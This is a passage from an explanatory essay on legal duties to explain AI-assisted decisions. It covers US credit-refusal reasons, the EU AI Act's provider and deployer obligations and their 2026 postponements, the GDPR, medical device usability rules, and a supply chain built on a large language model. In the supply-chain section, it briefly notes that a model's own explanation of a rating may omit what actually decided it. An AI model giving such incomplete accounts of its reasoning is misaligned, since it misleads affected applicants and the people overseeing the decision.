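American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. It isn't enough to tell applicants that their score was too low.

Regulation B's official interpretation describes ways to select the reasons when a model adds up points. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just reached the minimum score. Marta's comparison might look like this, with invented figures.

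| Factor | Marta | Average just above the minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 170 | 175 | −5 |
| Share of card limit in use | 85 | 140 | −55 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 95 | −35 |
| Income | 150 | 115 | +35 |
| Time at current address | 75 | 80 | −5 |
| Total | 540 | 605 | −65 |

The lender would name Marta's card use and the length of her credit history. It would not have to add that her history was too short, or explain why that matters. According to the official interpretation, a lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car if it was a real reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. A notice can therefore be accurate and lawful without giving Marta the understanding she wants.

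To fill in this table, the lender needs the points for each factor, which the vendor may not have supplied. Many machine-learning models don't work by adding points, so somebody has to choose another way to divide up the score, such as SHAP. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, not from such guidance, which the agency can withdraw, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025.

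The American rules specify more precisely than the European ones what the lender must send, but require less understanding. Neither set requires the lender to find out whether refused applicants can use what they receive.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls Marta's vendor the provider, because it sells the system under its own name, and the bank the deployer. Most of their duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. AI in a medical device is usually high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that an outside body has to assess (Annex I).

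In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. According to the law firm Cobalt, the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as creditworthiness assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

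| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Credit scoring | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | provider | make the output interpretable for deployers and supply instructions | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| 14 | provider | enable the deployer's staff to oversee the system | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| 26 | deployer | follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system | December 2027 | August 2028 |
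| 72 | provider | collect and analyse data on the system after sale | August 2026, on paper | August 2026, on paper |
| 86 | deployer | explain individual decisions to affected people | August 2026, on paper | only if the use is also in Annex III |

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the vendor to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and "use it appropriately". The instructions must be comprehensible to deployers and include the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Under Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. According to Recital 73, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, the vendor must identify suitable oversight measures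 before it sells the system.

Article 26 obliges the bank to follow the instructions it receives, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Article 86 also gives Marta the right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Austrian regulator RTR lists this explanation among deployers' obligations.

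Read literally, Article 13 requires the vendor to enable the bank to use the score properly, but not to answer Marta. It requires only enough transparency to meet the duties in one part of the Act, which includes Article 26 but not Article 86. The instructions must describe what the system can provide to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose system provides nothing of the kind might leave this out. A court could read Article 13 more generously, since using a score appropriately arguably includes being able to justify it. Until one does, the bank would be wise to use the purchase contract to require the vendor to supply what the bank needs to answer Marta.

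Article 86 may also add little in Marta's case, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that this makes it secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejected partly because of an AI ranking, since recruitment is also in Annex III but the consumer credit directive doesn't apply. But the parents of an infant screened with an approved version of the Norwegian hospital's tool would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 if the tool were high-risk only because it was a medical device.

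### Duties that apply only on paper

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 86, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to them. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for Article 86. The practical effect of both articles before December 2027 is doubtful, because they concern high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A refused applicant in December 2026 has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

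Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Parliament and Council kept an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, which lasts until somebody significantly changes the design. They also clarified that if one unit is sold before the rules apply, later copies of the same model are exempt too. If Marta's bank bought its model in 2026 and the vendor doesn't significantly change the design, the bank could still be using it years later without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities to comply even if their design hasn't changed, but a private bank has no such deadline.

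This exemption could discourage improvements. A vendor that discovers in 2028 that applicants need a different explanation might have to rebuild part of the model to provide it. If the change counts as significant, the vendor must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. Adding a sentence to a letter presumably would not count as significant, but it is not yet clear which larger changes would.

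### Whether anyone has to ask users what they need

All these rules specify who must supply an explanation, and usually who is responsible if it is missing. They are much less clear about who must find out what people need explained, and the wording of the AI Act mostly confirms this.

Article 13 comes close, because a vendor can hardly write comprehensible instructions without knowing something about its readers. But that knowledge can rest on assumptions. In managing a system's risks, a vendor must consider the knowledge and training "to be expected by the deployer" and the "presumable context" of use (Article 9), and it could presume both without consulting any deployers. A vendor may also test a system in real conditions with future deployers before selling it. The Omnibus extended this option to AI in products such as medical devices but did not make the testing mandatory.

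After the sale, Article 72 requires the vendor to collect data "actively and systematically" and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those include Article 13, so the vendor arguably has to keep checking whether banks can interpret the scores. This is the strongest basis in the Act for continuing elicitation, but the data may come from deployers or from other sources, and the vendor doesn't have to interview anyone. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. Including a question about what deployers and their customers fail to understand would make the duty more concrete.

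This monitoring is weaker for banks. Other deployers must monitor a system and, where relevant, send the vendor information for its own monitoring. A bank fulfils this duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Those rules may lead the bank to check whether the model predicts defaults accurately, but they don't necessarily require it to tell the vendor what refused applicants keep asking. The bank would have to pass that on through its own feedback channels.

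The clearest duty to consult affected people comes from the GDPR. A bank normally has to assess the risks to people's rights before it starts automated credit scoring, and "where appropriate" it must seek the views of those people or their representatives. Marta's bank could use that consultation to ask what refused applicants want to know. But the consultation concerns the use of their data in general, and the bank has some discretion to decide that consulting them isn't appropriate. The AI Act will also require deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They will have to identify the groups affected and plan how to handle complaints, but the Act's binding text doesn't require them to ask those groups what they need explained.

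Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and technology between December 2024 and March 2025 for *From Regulation to Interaction*. One complained that the Act "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Several feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations that satisfied the rules without helping anyone. Others thought that tools such as SHAP were too technical for most users, and that research should focus on what users need.

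These predictions come from people who volunteered out of the 50 the researchers contacted, and the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so they don't show that companies will do the minimum. The fear is still reasonable, because a supervisor can see at once whether instructions exist but would have to talk to users to learn whether they help. Dhaini and colleagues report that the experts largely agreed on a remedy, which was clearer guidance with separate rules for different sectors.

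### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets more specific rules for one sector. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of mistakes in use, taking into account the intended users' knowledge, experience and training, and where they work. Manufacturers commonly follow the international standard IEC 62366-1, under which they study who will use the device and how, test early versions on users to improve the design, and then test the finished interface to confirm that people can use it safely.

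This does count as elicitation, and it has to start before the sale. For the cerebral palsy tool, a manufacturer would probably have to test whether clinicians misread a score of 8% or take a high-risk moment on the timeline as proof that the model had reacted to a clenched fist. (The team at St. Olavs did not have to do this, because its trial counted as research.) But the purpose of the testing is to prevent harmful mistakes. Clinicians might read the score of 1% correctly and merely wish they could see what lay behind it, which is the kind of wish that led to the timeline. The device could then pass the test without anyone recording that wish as a requirement.

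After the sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information, including complaints and other feedback from users, and use it to look for ways to improve the device's usability and safety. This is closer to the work of a post-deployment team than anything in the AI Act, and it makes one organisation responsible for both the feedback and the design. A hospital that buys the device reports what happens, but the manufacturer decides what to change.

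For high-risk AI in a medical device, the two sets of rules will overlap from August 2028. Manufacturers may include the monitoring required by Article 72 in the system they already run for device law. The Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can avoid duplicate requirements. The articles it can limit in this way include Article 13, on interpretable output, and Article 14, on human oversight. If the Commission decided that usability testing was equivalent to Article 13, manufacturers would have a firmer duty to test with users but perhaps a weaker one to make a score interpretable. The hospital's duties under Article 26 would not change.

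### When a third firm supplies the model

The bank may later replace its scoring model with a product built on a large language model. One firm supplies the general-purpose model, a second uses it to build a program that rates applicants from their payslips and bank statements, and the bank uses the program. When the bank next refuses Marta, it cites "unstable income", and she asks what was unstable about it.

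Her rights are still against the bank. The second firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has to make the program's output interpretable for the bank. It can do much of this alone by recording which documents the program read, showing the bank the passages the program quoted, and running the assessment several more times without one of the payslips to see whether the rating changes. It can't look inside the model if it can only access it over the internet. It also can't rely on the model's own explanation, which may leave out what decided the rating.

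The supplier of the general-purpose model already has to document it for firms that build on it, and according to the law firm Reed Smith, these duties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, and the kinds of data used to train it. The second firm can use it to choose a model and connect it properly, but no one could learn from it why the program flagged Marta's income.

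Article 25 also requires the second firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the second firm needs to comply with the Act. Before the Omnibus passed, MLex reported that negotiators wanted to extend such duties to suppliers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final text explicitly mentions AI models and adds fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Like the rest of that part of the Act, the article applies to credit scoring only from December 2027.

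The agreement has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which limits what the second firm can demand. Nobody can yet reliably explain why a large language model gave a particular answer, so a supplier could fairly refuse to promise such explanations. The supplier could still agree to give notice before changing the model, since an explanation the second firm tested on one version may be wrong for the next.

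The bank's position changes if it builds the program itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* explains that a firm counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market or substantially modifies one. A bank that turns a general chatbot into a credit-scoring tool also becomes a provider, and then has to produce the instructions and the interpretable output as well as answer Marta.

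The original provider must give such a bank technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore rule out high-risk uses in its terms, and a bank that goes ahead anyway has all the duties of a provider with no right to that help. Even where the provider must help, *Article 25* leaves trade secrets protected. A bank therefore takes a greater risk by adapting a general chatbot for lending than by buying a product made for it.

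In the three-firm chain, the written agreement may help Marta more than any of the separate duties, because the second firm has to decide what information it needs before asking for it. To decide well, it has to know what the bank's customers ask. The Act doesn't require it to find out, and a firm that signs the agreement before speaking to any bank will probably ask its supplier for whatever the standard contract lists.
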